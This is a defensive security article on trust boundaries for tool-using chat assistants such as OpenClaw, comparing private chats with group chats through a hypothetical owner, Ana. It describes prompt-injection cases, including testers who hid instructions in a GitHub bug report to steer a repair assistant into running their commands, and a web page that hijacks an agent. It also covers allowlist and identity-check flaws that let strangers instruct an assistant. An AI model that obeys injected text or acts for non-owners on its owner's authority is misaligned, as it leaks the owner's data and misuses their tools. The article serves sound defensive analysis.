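# Trust Boundaries Between Private Chats and Group Chats for Tool-Using AI Assistants

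## What a tool-using chat assistant is and what a trust boundary separates

A tool-using chat assistant is a program that takes requests through an ordinary messaging app and carries them out with other software. It can search files, run commands, browse the web or send messages on behalf of the person who set it up. A large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, chooses the steps. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such AI agents by their tools from earlier chatbots, which could only reply with text. Agents can use the file system, network services and other programs, and some run code that the model has just written.

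The owner of an assistant is the person who set it up and controls its configuration and the machine it runs on. Anyone else who can send it a message, or put text where the assistant will read it, is a non-owner. The owner is normally the only person making requests in a private chat, but in a group, people the owner has never met may be able to instruct the same assistant, and everyone present sees its answers. A trust boundary is a point at which a system stops assuming that a message or person is trusted and enforces a check. How much of the owner's power people in the group gain depends on where these boundaries are and what they check.

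Much of the public knowledge about these assistants comes from OpenClaw, an open-source project whose code, documentation and flaws anyone can read. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports that the project was released in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, and took its present name on January 29. Within weeks, more than 200,000 GitHub users had starred it. Security researchers filed 470 advisories against it between January 31 and April 15, a number that reflects the attention the project drew as well as the quality of its code.

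Large companies brought the same idea to the general public in the autumn of 2026. In September, Meta (2026) launched Muse, a personal agent that people message in its own app or in WhatsApp. Priyadarshini (2026), in *OpenAI now lets you text your ChatGPT Dot agent*, reported that in late October OpenAI began letting Pro subscribers text their Dots, agents inside ChatGPT, from their phones' messaging apps. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, Dots can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and on December 2 OpenAI lowered the price of the subscription needed to use them from $100 a month to $20.

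### One request, from message to reply

Ana, a hypothetical owner, runs an OpenClaw assistant on her laptop. She messages it privately on WhatsApp and has also added it to the WhatsApp group of a club she belongs to. The group has twelve people, three of whom she does not know.

Ana sends the assistant a private message asking it to find the invoice and send it to her. WhatsApp delivers the message to the gateway, which OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes as a single long-running program that holds all the messaging connections on a machine. Each platform, such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack, has its own adapter, which is code that translates between the platform and the gateway. The adapter checks whether the sender may use the assistant at all, works out which conversation the message belongs to, and passes it on to a queue. Platforms sometimes deliver a message twice after a dropped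 connection, so the gateway also keeps a short-lived record of incoming messages and discards duplicates.

The conversation matters because the model sees only the history that the software supplies with each call. OpenClaw stores that history in sessions, and a session is one conversation as the model will see it. OpenClaw's *Session management* explains that, by default, all private chats share a single session, while each group has its own. *The main session* says this sharing lets an owner ask for something on the phone, follow up from the laptop, and find the same context in both places. So Ana's invoice request goes into the "main" session, next to whatever she asked yesterday on Telegram. The club's messages go into a separate session, although the main one does receive short notices of activity in the group. Her laptop stores both histories.

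If the assistant is idle, a new message starts a run at once. If it is already working in that session, the message joins the current run by default, according to OpenClaw's *Messages*. In a private chat, this lets Ana correct her request partway through ("the March one"). Members of a group all share one session, so the correction could come from someone other than the person who made the request.

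Next, the part of the program that manages the model, the agent runtime, puts together the model's input. It consists of standing instruction files, the instructions for any installed add-ons, the earlier conversation and Ana's new message. The runtime sends all this to a model provider, which is usually an outside company, though an owner can also run a model locally. The model's answer to Ana's request is a tool call: a piece of structured output that names a tool and the details it needs, in this case perhaps a shell command that searches her documents folder for files with "invoice" in the name. (A shell is the text interface through which a user or a program gives commands to an operating system.)

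So far the model has only produced text, which the surrounding software turns into an action. Suwansathit and colleagues describe the output of such a model as "itself a control signal". Agents differ in this way from conventional programs, whose code fixes in advance what they can do. The runtime handles some tool calls itself, such as reading a file. It sends shell commands back through the gateway to a privileged process on the laptop, which checks each one against the owner's policy before running it. If the owner has set up a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the machine, the command runs there. Otherwise it runs directly on the laptop, with full access to files and running programs.

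The search finds three files. Their names go back into the model's input as text, and the model responds with another tool call, perhaps to open one of the files and check the date. This loop of output, action and result continues until the model produces a reply instead of a tool call. The reply, with the invoice attached, then goes from the runtime through the gateway to Ana on WhatsApp.

Now suppose one of the three strangers types the same words in the club group, and the assistant's settings let the message through. The gateway selects the club's session, adds a label with the sender's name, and will post the reply to the group. The laptop is the same and, unless Ana has arranged otherwise, so are the tools, which can search the same documents folder. But "me" now refers to the stranger, and if the model complies, the whole club receives Ana's invoice.

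### Acting on someone else's authority

Host-level tools are tools that act on the owner's real machine and accounts, such as a shell, file access, or a browser where the owner is already logged in. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the assistant can execute arbitrary shell commands, read and write files, use the network, and message anyone on a messaging platform it has been given access to. The default settings assume one trusted owner and let commands run on the host without an approval prompt, which the project calls an intentional choice for convenience.

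Meta writes that Muse, by contrast, runs on a dedicated virtual machine in the cloud, where a second agent must approve anything that goes out to the internet, and that Muse asks the person before it sends an email or makes a purchase. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that Dots also have their own cloud computers. Running an agent in the cloud gives the files on the owner's laptop some protection from its mistakes. It does much less to protect the mailbox, calendar and shopping accounts that the owner has connected, because the agent needs access to them to be useful.

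Wherever the tools run, a person who can instruct the assistant gains some of the tools' power. OpenClaw's documentation calls this delegated tool authority and states that everyone who can message a tool-enabled agent shares it. The stranger in Ana's club has no password to her laptop and no account on it, but can send requests to a program that has both.

This problem has been known in computer security as the "confused deputy" since 1988, when Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, in a system directory. The compiler wrote usage statistics to a file in that directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there. The compiler also let users choose a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing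 records were in the same directory, and one day a user chose the billing file. The operating system allowed the compiler to write there because it had permission, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy looks for a faulty line of code and finds none. The compiler could have refused file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have refused names in the system directory, but that directory got its name only after the programmers wrote the code, and some people had every right to write there. A special rule for the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Hardy concludes that the compiler held authority from both the company and the user, and had no way to state which authority it was using at a given moment. It was a confused deputy, acting for others with powers they had lent it but unable to keep those powers separate,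 and this could cause harm even if the user intended none.

Ana's assistant is in much the same position when it answers the club. When it opens her documents folder at a stranger's request, the operating system checks only whether Ana, who started the program, may read those files. The case is worse than Hardy's in one respect, because the compiler's user at least had authority over his own files. The stranger has no authority on Ana's laptop, so everything the assistant does there for the stranger, it does on Ana's authority.

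Tymshare first tried a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" and declare whose permission it was using, but soon found programs that needed more than two sets of permissions. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A user who wants output in a certain file must then hand over a capability for that file, and a user who has none for the billing records cannot make the compiler overwrite them. Similarly, the stranger's request would fail because he or she has no capability for Ana's invoices. By contrast, a general-purpose shell tool accepts a file name from anyone and acts with all the access its process has.

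### Prompt injection, and where a boundary can stand

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its owner did not authorise. The text need not look like a request or come from anyone in the conversation. It works because the model receives the owner's instructions and outside material, such as a web page, an email or a forwarded message, mixed together as text. By contrast, the compiler in Hardy's "The Confused Deputy" received the user's file name separately from its own code.

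Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research encountered the problem in 2025 when they tested a proprietary assistant that diagnosed and repaired bugs in software projects on GitHub. Their attacker was an outsider who could view a project's code and file bug reports but could not change anything. The testers put instructions in a bug report that were hidden on the ordinary web page but visible to the assistant, which read the raw text. When a well-meaning project owner asked the assistant to look into the report, the testers were able to corrupt the repairs it proposed, and they went on to run their own commands on the company's servers. The owner could not see the text that steered the assistant, yet the developers had reasoned that anyone who sends it a report consents to everything it then does.

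The assistant in that test ran on open-source models from 2025, so the result is a poor guide to how readily a late-2026 model would obey such text. The test also shows a problem that depends less on the model. The person who triggered the assistant was entitled to do so and would have passed an identity check, but the harmful instructions came from someone else, and the tools were powerful enough to carry them out. Ana can create the same situation without the club by asking her assistant in private to summarise an email from a stranger.

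For this reason a boundary that depends on the model's good judgement is a weak one. In OpenClaw's documentation, the owner first decides who may talk to the assistant, then where it may act and with which tools, and only then considers the model, on the assumption that somebody will manage to manipulate it. Most failures, in OpenClaw's account, are simple cases in which "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". The project likewise closes reports of prompt injection as no defect unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. This rule is consistent with assuming that the model can be fooled, since another demonstration of that reveals no new hole and what matters is what the fooled model could reach. The rule may also seem convenient for a maintainer with hundreds of advisories to answer.

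It also rules out standing instructions and separate sessions as boundaries. Ana could write in her standing instructions that the assistant must never share her files with the club. That makes a leak less likely, but the instruction is still just text in the model's input, alongside whatever the club members have written. The club's separate session isn't a boundary either. In OpenClaw's terms, the key that identifies a session is a routing selector, not an authorization token. It determines which history the model sees but doesn't grant or deny anyone permission to do anything.

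Only ordinary code along the invoice's path can reliably enforce a check. The adapter can reject a message before it reaches the model. The gateway can leave quoted or forwarded text out of the model's input, or withhold the shell from any run that starts in the club group. A sandbox can block a command from accessing the documents folder, and a final check can stop a reply before it goes out to the group. Ana has set up none of these for the club. She shares one gateway with three people she does not know, and OpenClaw supports only one trust boundary per gateway.

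## How the threats differ between a private chat and a group

In Ana's private chat, Ana asks the questions, reads the answers and owns the files. In the club's group chat, these can be three different people. The same difference affects Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that can take messages from Telegram and Discord. In a private chat, developers could check the identity of either the sender or the chat. Anthropic's *Channels reference* tells them to check the sender's, because in a group the two differ and checking the chat's would let any member put text into the owner's session.

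A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can do and what they want. The table compares a private chat that only the owner can use with a group chat where members can instruct an assistant that still has all the owner's tools.

| | Private chat, owner only | Group, tools unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Who can give instructions | The owner | Every member whose messages the settings let through |
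| Text the model reads that is not a request | Emails, web pages, files, material the owner pastes or forwards | All of that, plus other members' messages, quotes and forwards |
| Who sees the reply | The owner | Everyone in the room |
| What an attacker can steal or damage | Whatever the tools can reach | The same, plus the group's own conversation |
| How stolen data gets out | The attacker needs a tool that sends it somewhere | The reply is enough |
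| Who might notice | The owner, who sees every request and reply | Members, who see replies but don't know what is normal, and the owner if she is reading |

Even members who cannot instruct the assistant may be able to influence it. According to OpenClaw's *Groups*, a group message that does not mention the assistant does not normally start a run, but the gateway keeps it as context for the next one, and by default the assistant also receives quoted and forwarded text, no matter who wrote it. In its documentation for Claude Code in Slack, Anthropic warns that Claude may follow directions in other messages of the conversation and advises people to use it only in conversations they trust.

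Group members can read the assistant's replies, which makes an attack easier. An attacker who hides instructions in an email to Ana must get the model to mistake the text for an instruction, and then get the stolen data sent back, perhaps in an outgoing email or a web request. A hostile club member only has to send an ordinary request and read the answer in the group, and can rephrase the request if the assistant refuses.

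The extra people in a group may not notice when the assistant misuses its tools, because OpenClaw leaves its summaries of tool activity out of the chat by default. The club sees the final answer but not the commands behind it. The members also don't know what Ana has permitted, and Ana may have muted the group. In a private chat, Ana knows what she asked, but she may never see the hidden text in a web page that changed what the assistant did. In both cases, the best record is in the session transcripts and gateway logs on her laptop. OpenClaw tells owners to examine these files after an incident, but the club members cannot read them.

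### Who might misuse the assistant

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, call their attacker "untrusted-but-admitted", meaning anyone whose content reaches the agent by a route the owner has opened but whom the owner does not personally trust. This includes group members, email senders, web page authors, add-on publishers, and private contacts whom the owner has approved but hardly knows. The attacker has no physical access to the machine, no administrator rights on it and no help from the model's provider, and cannot bypass the approval step for private chats. The attacker's goals include stealing files or contacts, changing the agent's later behaviour, running up the owner's bill, and making the agent act towards other people as if on the owner's instructions.

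In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) also assume an attacker with modest powers, who can only place text where an agent will process it, such as a channel, document or web page. Any harm comes from operations the agent already has permission to perform. Zha and Wang accept that a personal assistant's design may be reasonable as long as its messages come from one trusted operator. Shared messaging weakens that assumption because an agent with tools then processes text from anyone in the conversation.

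The broad category "untrusted-but-admitted" works well in both papers, which study text that persists or spreads. It is too broad for comparing private chats with group chats because it includes both the stranger in Ana's club and the writer of a web page, and only the stranger can make a request and read the answer.

**The owner** is the defender in Maloyan and Namiot's model, but Ana can accidentally do harm in the club, for example by asking there for something only she should see. She is also a risk to the others, because her laptop stores what they write and her assistant sends it to a model provider they did not choose.

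**A known member** is someone Ana trusts with club business, but not necessarily with her documents folder. A member who means no harm may still ask the assistant to list her files, either to see what it can do or to make the others laugh.

**An unknown member** may do the same on purpose. According to OpenClaw's documentation, people who message the assistant can be expected to try to trick it, talk it into giving them access to data, and probe for details of the owner's systems. A member can probe in a group without raising much suspicion, since asking which accounts the assistant can use looks like ordinary interest.

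**A compromised account** belongs to a person the owner trusts, but someone else controls it, so it passes any check on the sender's identity. Mitiga, a security company, describes Slack as an attractive target because many bots and integrations there act on a simple message, and one stolen account can do wide damage. Ana's private chat has only one account to steal, but whoever steals it can use all of the assistant's tools with nobody else watching.

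The person who wrote a forwarded message may be outside the group and may not know that the assistant exists. A sender check applies to the person who forwarded the message. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) separates the right to deliver a message from the right to approve an action and the right to carry it out. In its example, an agent can pass on a claim that someone has approved a reimbursement without being entitled to approve or pay it. In the club, someone might forward a note in which the treasurer writes that Ana has agreed to share her accounts. The person forwarding it may believe it, but the assistant still has no evidence that Ana agreed.

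**An automated integration** is a program, such as a calendar bot or a company's server alert system, that posts in the conversation or sends events directly to the assistant. A genuine program can still pass on text written by an outsider, as when a support bot copies a customer's complaint into a Slack channel. OpenClaw therefore treats the content of these events as untrusted even when the owner controls the system that sends them.

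**Another agent** may be in a group chat because a second member also has an assistant. In Zha and Wang's model, the agents in a shared channel have unequal powers. One may be able only to edit files and send messages while another can run any code, and each treats the other's messages as a normal part of its work. An attacker who can steer the weaker agent may be able to use the stronger one through it. A private chat can also involve other agents, since an assistant can hand them parts of a task, but there the owner's software has at least chosen them.

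### Why everyone who can ask shares the tools

An assistant acts with its own permissions, whoever makes the request. Unless an earlier rule has looked up the sender, that person's identity is lost by the time a shell command starts on Ana's laptop.

Suppose the assistant can perform a set of actions *A*, and a member could already perform a set *R* on Ana's machine and accounts without it. Once the member can instruct the assistant, they can attempt everything in *R* or *A*. Ana gains only convenience, since she could already do everything in *A* herself. For the stranger, *R* is empty, so they gain all of *A* except what the model declines to do. Ana gave the stranger this access by letting a tool-enabled assistant answer in a room they were in, even though she never typed in a permission for them.

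OpenClaw's documentation warns that in a Slack workspace where everyone can message the bot, text from one sender can affect files, devices or answers that the others rely on. According to OpenClaw's current trust model, an agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can also, by default, list, read and search every session on the gateway. A club member could therefore ask the agent about things Ana wrote in private, even though the club has its own session.

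*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes a strict standard. Even if an attacker controls everything the model writes, they should be unable to exceed the authority that someone explicitly delegated to the agent or use a stolen credential elsewhere, and the agent should leave a record of who was responsible. The standard rightly does not rely on the model's judgement. However, its limit on authority protects little when the delegation is broad. If Ana has delegated access to her whole laptop, an agent that gives her invoices to the club is still within its authority. The record-keeping condition is harder to meet in a group, because a log of only the agent's actions does not identify which of twelve people asked for them.

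In Claude Tag, Anthropic's Slack product, channel members share authority over the agent's accounts instead of one person's. Anthropic's *How agent identity works* explains that Claude acts in channels through its own service accounts, which belong to the agent and not to any person. An administrator decides what these accounts can reach in each channel. Anthropic states that everyone who asks there gets the same access, sees the work and can reply to steer it. A one-to-one chat uses the individual's own Claude account and connected services. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* recommends such chats for tasks like drafting email, which use tools that should never be in a channel. A colleague who misuses Claude in a channel can still damage whatever the channel's accounts reach, but can't get into anyone's personal mailbox by default. Ana's assistant lacks this separation because it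 was set up as her personal assistant and later added to the club's chat.

Approval prompts give the decision back to the owner only if the system can verify who is answering. Claude Code can forward its prompts to a chat app with a five-letter code that the reply must include. The code links the reply to a particular request but does not identify the sender. In a group, everyone could read the code, and Anthropic therefore warns that anyone able to reply through the channel can approve or deny tool use. Developers should turn the feature on only for channels that authenticate the sender.

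### What group size adds

If each member independently has the same chance *p* of being hostile or having a compromised account, the chance that a group of *n* members includes at least one such person is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The true value of *p* is unknown. If it is 1%, the chance is 1% for one member, 9.6% for ten and 39.5% for fifty, and it passes 50% at 69 members. For the eleven members of Ana's club besides her, it is 10.5%.

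Ana would not assign the same risk to everyone. She might put the eight people she knows at 0.2% each and the three strangers at 3% each. The total barely changes, to 10.2%, but the risk from the strangers alone is 8.7%, compared with 1.6% from the eight acquaintances alone. On these invented numbers, removing the three strangers would reduce the risk far more than removing half the group at random.

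The assumption of independence is harder to defend. People in a group often have the same employer, use the same login system or joined through the same friend. One phishing campaign can compromise several accounts, and one hostile person can join under several names. Suppose fifty accounts all depend on a single login system with a 1% chance of failing. The chance of at least one compromised account is then 1%, rather than the 39.5% it would be if the accounts failed independently, but a failure compromises all fifty. If each account had a 1% chance of being compromised but no two could be compromised at once, the chance of at least one would be 50%. The expected number of compromised accounts is 0.5 in all three cases.

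Shared causes of compromise matter most for safeguards that rely on other members. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* gives the example of a rule that requires approval from any two of three people. If each person has an independent 1% risk of being compromised, an attacker controls at least two of them about 0.03% of the time. If one failure compromises all three, the chance is 1%, about thirty times higher.

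The formula also treats *p* as fixed while the group grows. An open invitation link may attract people who are more likely to be hostile than the founding members, and word that the assistant has access to something valuable may attract people who want it. The model may also read text from people outside the group, since any member can forward a message. Restricting who may instruct the assistant reduces the number of people who can make requests, but text from a larger number of people may still reach the model. The presence of a hostile member also doesn't mean an attack will succeed, and even a large group may have little to lose if the assistant has no tools to misuse and no private data within reach.

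### Private chats are exposed too

An assistant in a private chat can still be attacked through content that outsiders write. Anyone who knows Ana's address can email her, and anyone can publish a web page. OpenClaw's documentation counts such content as a threat even if only the owner can message the assistant. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks through web pages, retrieved documents, emails and tool output. It also cites a report by the security company Oasis that a malicious web page could hijack an OpenClaw agent on the visitor's own machine during ordinary browsing, with no plugin and no deliberate action by the user, so keeping her chat private would not have protected Ana.

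The assistant usually also has the most power in the private chat. For owners who want both private chats and public groups, OpenClaw suggests giving the assistant full tools on the owner's machine in private chats and restricted tools in a sandbox in groups. This is sensible, but it means that a successful injection through Ana's email could do more damage than a hostile club member could.

Strangers can also use private chats, because OpenClaw lets owners open private messages to anyone on a platform. Unless the owner has changed the shared main session, a stranger's request runs with the owner's earlier conversation in the model's input, and no one else is there to see the exchange. OpenClaw's documentation recommends a separate session for each sender when several people can write to the assistant, but notes that this protects the context, not the machine. It also accepts an assistant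 shared by a company team, provided that everyone belongs to one trust boundary, the assistant does only business work, and it runs on a dedicated machine with its own accounts and no one's personal logins. A team assistant set up this way is safer than one that accepts private messages from anyone, by almost any measure in the table.

This objection is enough to reject a rule of trusting private chats and distrusting groups. Anthropic's default for Claude Tag uses a different test, keeping Claude off in any channel that includes a guest from outside the organisation, whatever the channel's size. But the two cases still differ, because an email author has to deceive the model, while a group member may only have to ask.

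Better models help protect against deception. Pluto Security, a company that tested Claude Tag, reports that Claude refused its injection attempts in Slack messages, GitHub issues and project documents. But a vendor's failed attempts reveal little about how Claude would fare against a patient attacker, and OpenClaw cites published success rates above 80% against leading defences once attackers adapt to them. Pluto also found that anyone in a channel can use whatever credentials an administrator has attached to it. This would remain true even if the model refused every injection, because the assistant is meant to answer plain requests from permitted members.

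### Differences of kind and of degree

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that serving several people is a "qualitative shift" from serving one. An agent with a single principal, a person it acts for, chooses the action *a* with the highest value *u*(*a*) to that person. With several principals, each person *i* has a separate measure of value *Uᵢ*, and the agent must maximise the weighted sum Σ *wᵢUᵢ*(*a*) over the actions that a policy permits. The policy sets whose request takes priority in a conflict and who may learn what. The weights *wᵢ* must come from outside the conversation, because the messages don't determine how much each person's wishes should count.

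The assistant in Ana's club could treat her as its only principal, giving her interests a weight of one in the sum and everyone else's a weight of zero. This design is coherent and probably the one most owners have in mind. However, the software must still identify which messages are Ana's and limit what the other members may learn, and neither problem arises in a private chat that only she can use. The design is also a poor fit for a club that added the assistant so that its members could use it.

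A group chat differs in kind from a private chat because the person making a request, the owner of the files and the people reading the answer can all be different. People with no rights over the owner's files can make ordinary requests and read the results in the chat, without needing another way to get the information out. The same separation exists in a private inbox that anyone can message, but there is very little of it in a team whose members all have a right to everything the assistant can reach.

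Most of the other differences are a matter of degree. Both settings expose the model to text from outsiders, and a busy mailbox may bring in more of it than a quiet group. The chance that somebody is hostile or compromised rises with the number of people who can take part, and how much it rises depends on who they are and what they have in common. The possible damage depends on which tools and accounts the model can reach, and an owner can restrict these more for a group than for a private chat. Whether anyone notices an attack depends on who is watching and what the software shows them. If Ana removed the three strangers from the club, she would reduce the risk of a hostile request but not her exposure to a malicious email.

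## Deciding who may wake the assistant

Ana can stop the three strangers' requests without removing them from the club. Her gateway can discard their messages before the model reads them, so the messages can't influence what it does. OpenClaw uses ordinary code to decide which messages to discard, with one set of rules for private chats and another for rooms.

### Private chats

Suppose Ben, a friend of Ana's from the club, sends her assistant a private message for the first time. By default, OpenClaw uses a procedure called pairing. The gateway ignores his message and sends him a short code. Ana lists the pending requests on her laptop and approves the one with Ben's code by typing a command. The gateway then adds his account to a stored list of approved senders. The code expires after an hour, and by default each platform can have only three requests pending at a time. That limit keeps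 strangers from flooding Ana with requests, though three strangers could presumably fill the queue and keep Ben waiting.

A pairing code links a request to an account, but it doesn't prove who is using the account. Anyone can call themselves Ben and ask for a code. Ana can guard against this by approving a code only after Ben has given it to her some other way, such as over the phone.

An owner can replace pairing with one of three simpler modes. In allowlist mode, the gateway blocks everyone not already on the owner's list and sends no codes. In disabled mode, it ignores all private messages. In open mode, it accepts them from anyone, but only if the owner has also added the wildcard "*" to the allowlist, so one careless change cannot open the assistant to the public. OpenClaw warns that the wildcard also effectively lets everyone on that platform use the assistant's slash commands, which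 are typed instructions that control the program directly.

Pairing became the default in January 2026. Before that, an assistant whose owner had set no allowlist could be open to anyone. The risk was greatest for Telegram bots that strangers could discover. OpenClaw's *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026), release notes from when the project was called Clawdbot, urged owners to update as soon as possible.

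GitLab's *GHSA-gw85-xp4q-5gp9* (2026), an entry in the company's database of software flaws, describes a fault in OpenClaw's adapter for Synology Chat, a workplace chat service. In two versions from February, if the owner chose allowlist mode but listed no one, the adapter let any sender through when it should have blocked everyone. An owner who sent a test message would have received a reply, so the setup would have seemed to work.

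### Rooms

OpenClaw checks each message in the club's group against the group policy, then the allowlists, then mention gating. If the policy is "disabled", the gateway drops every group message. If it is "open", the gateway skips the allowlists. If it is "allowlist", the current default, the gateway lets through only messages from rooms and senders the owner has permitted, and an empty list blocks everyone. Mention gating then lets a message start a run only if it mentions the assistant.

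Suppose Ana has permitted the club's group and listed herself as the only allowed sender. If she mentions the assistant there, it answers. If she writes "see you all on Thursday", her message passes both lists but doesn't mention the assistant, so it doesn't answer. A stranger who mentions the assistant gets no answer because OpenClaw checks the sender list before it checks for a mention. A stranger who replies to one of the assistant's earlier messages gets no answer either. OpenClaw counts such a reply as a mention on most platforms, but the sender must still be on the allowlist.

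The "allowlist" policy uses a list of senders on WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal, iMessage and Microsoft Teams, but a list of channels on Discord and Slack. An owner who moves from WhatsApp to Slack and keeps the same policy therefore permits channels instead of individual senders, and in a large workspace many people may be able to post in a permitted channel. For owners who want to allow the same people on several platforms, OpenClaw offers reusable sender lists. Its *access groups* page describes them as aliases for allowlists, which don't approve pairing requests or grant tools by themselves. A list can follow the membership of a Discord channel, in which case whoever manages that channel also decides who can use the assistant.

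Without mention gating, an assistant in a busy room might answer every joke and birthday greeting, and each answer costs the owner money. But the gate only filters for relevance, and anyone who can post in the room can pass it by mentioning the assistant. If the owner hasn't set patterns for recognising mentions, OpenClaw derives them from the assistant's name, so an assistant called Max may wake whenever the group discusses a member called Max. If the gateway can't detect mentions at all, it doesn't enforce the check.

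OpenClaw's adapter for Twitch, a live-streaming service with public chat rooms, left some assistants with mention gating as their only check. OpenClaw had documented its allowlist of Twitch user IDs as a strict limit. According to GitLab, the adapter didn't enforce the allowlist, so any Twitch user who could mention the assistant could reach it unless the owner had also restricted access by role. The flaw affected only owners who had installed the optional plugin, but those owners may well have had large audiences.

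### How the default changed from open to closed

For a short time, mention gating was the only default check on every platform. In early January 2026, OpenClaw described the group policy as a setting for only WhatsApp and Telegram. By January 10, it had documented the policy for six platforms, with "open" as the default, and told owners that anyone in a group could trigger the assistant by mentioning it.

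This default was riskier than it may sound. WhatsApp has no separate bot user, so an assistant linked to the owner's number can see every group the owner belongs to. Someone who set one up for private use could have made it available to colleagues, neighbours and the parents of their children's classmates without inviting it to any groups.

A commit (a recorded change to a program's source) titled *fix: default groupPolicy to allowlist* confirms the project's change to a closed default. It replaced "open" with "allowlist" for WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord, Slack, Signal and iMessage, and added a test for each. It also made the program's diagnostic tool warn owners whose groups were open. The commit most likely dates from after January 10, when the documentation still had the old default, and before the project's first renaming later that month, since the files still used the name Clawdbot.

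The commit also reversed the project's advice. The Telegram guide had said that most users want the open policy with a few named groups. It now recommended the allowlist policy with both named groups and named senders. The commit left one outdated line just below the new default, where the introduction to groups still said that anyone in the group could trigger the assistant. The current version limits this to allowlisted senders.

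OpenClaw has since closed some more gaps. If an owner has not configured a platform at all, its group policy defaults to "allowlist", even if the general setting is looser. The project's security audit command can also switch common open group policies to allowlists. But a safe default helps only if the adapter applies it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-33578* (2026), the adapters for Google Chat and for personal accounts on Zalo, a Vietnamese messaging service, silently changed the sender policy from "allowlist" to "open" when the owner had listed permitted rooms but no permitted senders. An owner could hardly have noticed, because the configuration file still contained the stricter setting.

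### Why approval in private does not carry over

Once Ana has paired with Ben, he can ask the assistant for things in private. If he mentions the assistant in the club's group, the gateway should still ignore him, because pairing unlocks only private chats. OpenClaw calls this a common confusion, which is understandable because Ana has already decided that she trusts Ben.

But letting Ben wake the assistant in the group exposes more, because the three strangers can read whatever it tells him there. Ana may be happy for Ben to check her calendar, but not in front of the club.

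Owners could easily miss one exception. On WhatsApp and several other platforms, if Ana hasn't made a list of group senders, the gateway uses the private allowlist in her configuration file instead. Ben would then be a permitted sender in the group if she had written his number into that file, but not if she had paired with him, even though both methods give him the same access in private.

Several adapters failed to keep private and group approvals separate. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-26328* (2026), people the owner had approved through pairing could pass the iMessage adapter's group allowlist. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.2.14. According to GitLab's *GHSA-25pw-4h6w-qwvm* (2026), the adapter for BlueBubbles, another way of connecting to iMessage, still had the same flaw in version 2026.2.25. OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2026) lists a third such fix, for Nextcloud Talk.

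OpenClaw treats the BlueBubbles flaw as an inconsistency in authorisation, not as an escalation of anyone's power over the host. This is mostly fair for tools, since a paired sender could already use the assistant in private, but less fair to the owner's privacy. OSV's *CVE-2026-26328* (2026), a record of the iMessage flaw in another vulnerability database, rates it 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale and counts no loss of confidentiality. That seems too lenient, since the assistant posts its answers where everyone in the group can read them.

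### Names that someone else can take

An allowlist's reliability also depends on which account detail it checks. Messaging platforms commonly give each account a permanent identifier, often a long number, and let the user choose a readable name that can change later. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw's adapters had repeatedly checked the name.

Nextcloud Talk is the chat component of Nextcloud, which organisations use to run their own file storage. Every account there has a permanent ID and a display name. An owner who put "alice" on the allowlist meant the account with that ID, but the adapter also accepted any account whose display name was "alice". Users could change their display names without special rights, so anyone on the server could become a permitted sender in a few seconds. The name matching was deliberate, since the code recorded how each sender had matched the list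 and included "name" as one of the possible values. The developers had accepted names as a convenience and had not considered that an attacker could choose one. They fixed the flaw by deleting the name comparison.

The problem is subtler on Telegram, where each account has a permanent number and, if the user wants one, a username such as @alice. Usernames are unreliable identifiers even though only one account can hold each at a time, because the holder can give one up and somebody else can then claim it. An owner who had listed @alice to admit a friend would then admit a stranger without having changed anything.

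The January documentation presented username matching on Telegram as a feature, with "@alice" as a sample entry. One of the developers' automated tests checked that the gateway accepted a group message from a sender whom the owner had listed by username. When they fixed the flaw, they kept the test but changed "allows" to "blocks" in its title and reversed the expected result, so the gateway must now block the same message. The original test had passed because the gateway did what the developers intended, but that behavior was unsafe.

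Dropping usernames would have locked out people whom owners had good reason to admit, so the project added a repair tool that looks up each listed username with Telegram and replaces it with the account's number. The right people keep their access if they still hold their usernames. If @alice already belonged to someone else, the tool would give that stranger a permanent place on the list, so owners with old entries would do well to check them by hand. Usernames left in the configuration now match nobody and produce a warning. An undated copy of OpenClaw's groups page combines the newer closed default with the older advice that usernames work, so some owners may have read both.

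Other adapters relied on different changeable labels. The Google Chat adapter accepted a sender's email address as well as the permanent ID, according to GitLab's *GHSA-chm2-m3w2-wcxm* (2026). GitLab's *GHSA-f5mf-3r52-r83w* (2026) reports that in the adapter for personal Zalo accounts, a different group could pass as a permitted one by using the same name, provided that the owner's sender list was also permissive.

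People keep going back to names because they can read them. Ana can see at once that somebody is missing from a list of names, but she would have to look up every entry in a list of nine-digit numbers. OpenClaw still lets owners match by name on Discord, Slack, Google Chat, Microsoft Teams and some other platforms, but the setting is off by default, its name begins with "dangerously", and the security audit reports it. The current Telegram setup is a better compromise, since the owner types a username and the program stores the number.

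Even a permanent number doesn't reliably identify the sender if the message that carries it can be forged. Some platforms deliver messages through a webhook, which means they send a request to a web address that belongs to the gateway. The gateway then has to verify that the request came from the platform. In Telegram's optional webhook mode, OpenClaw accepted requests without this check if the owner had set no secret. An attacker who could reach the address could then invent a message, fill in the owner's number as the sender, and get past the allowlist.

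### What the advisory study counted

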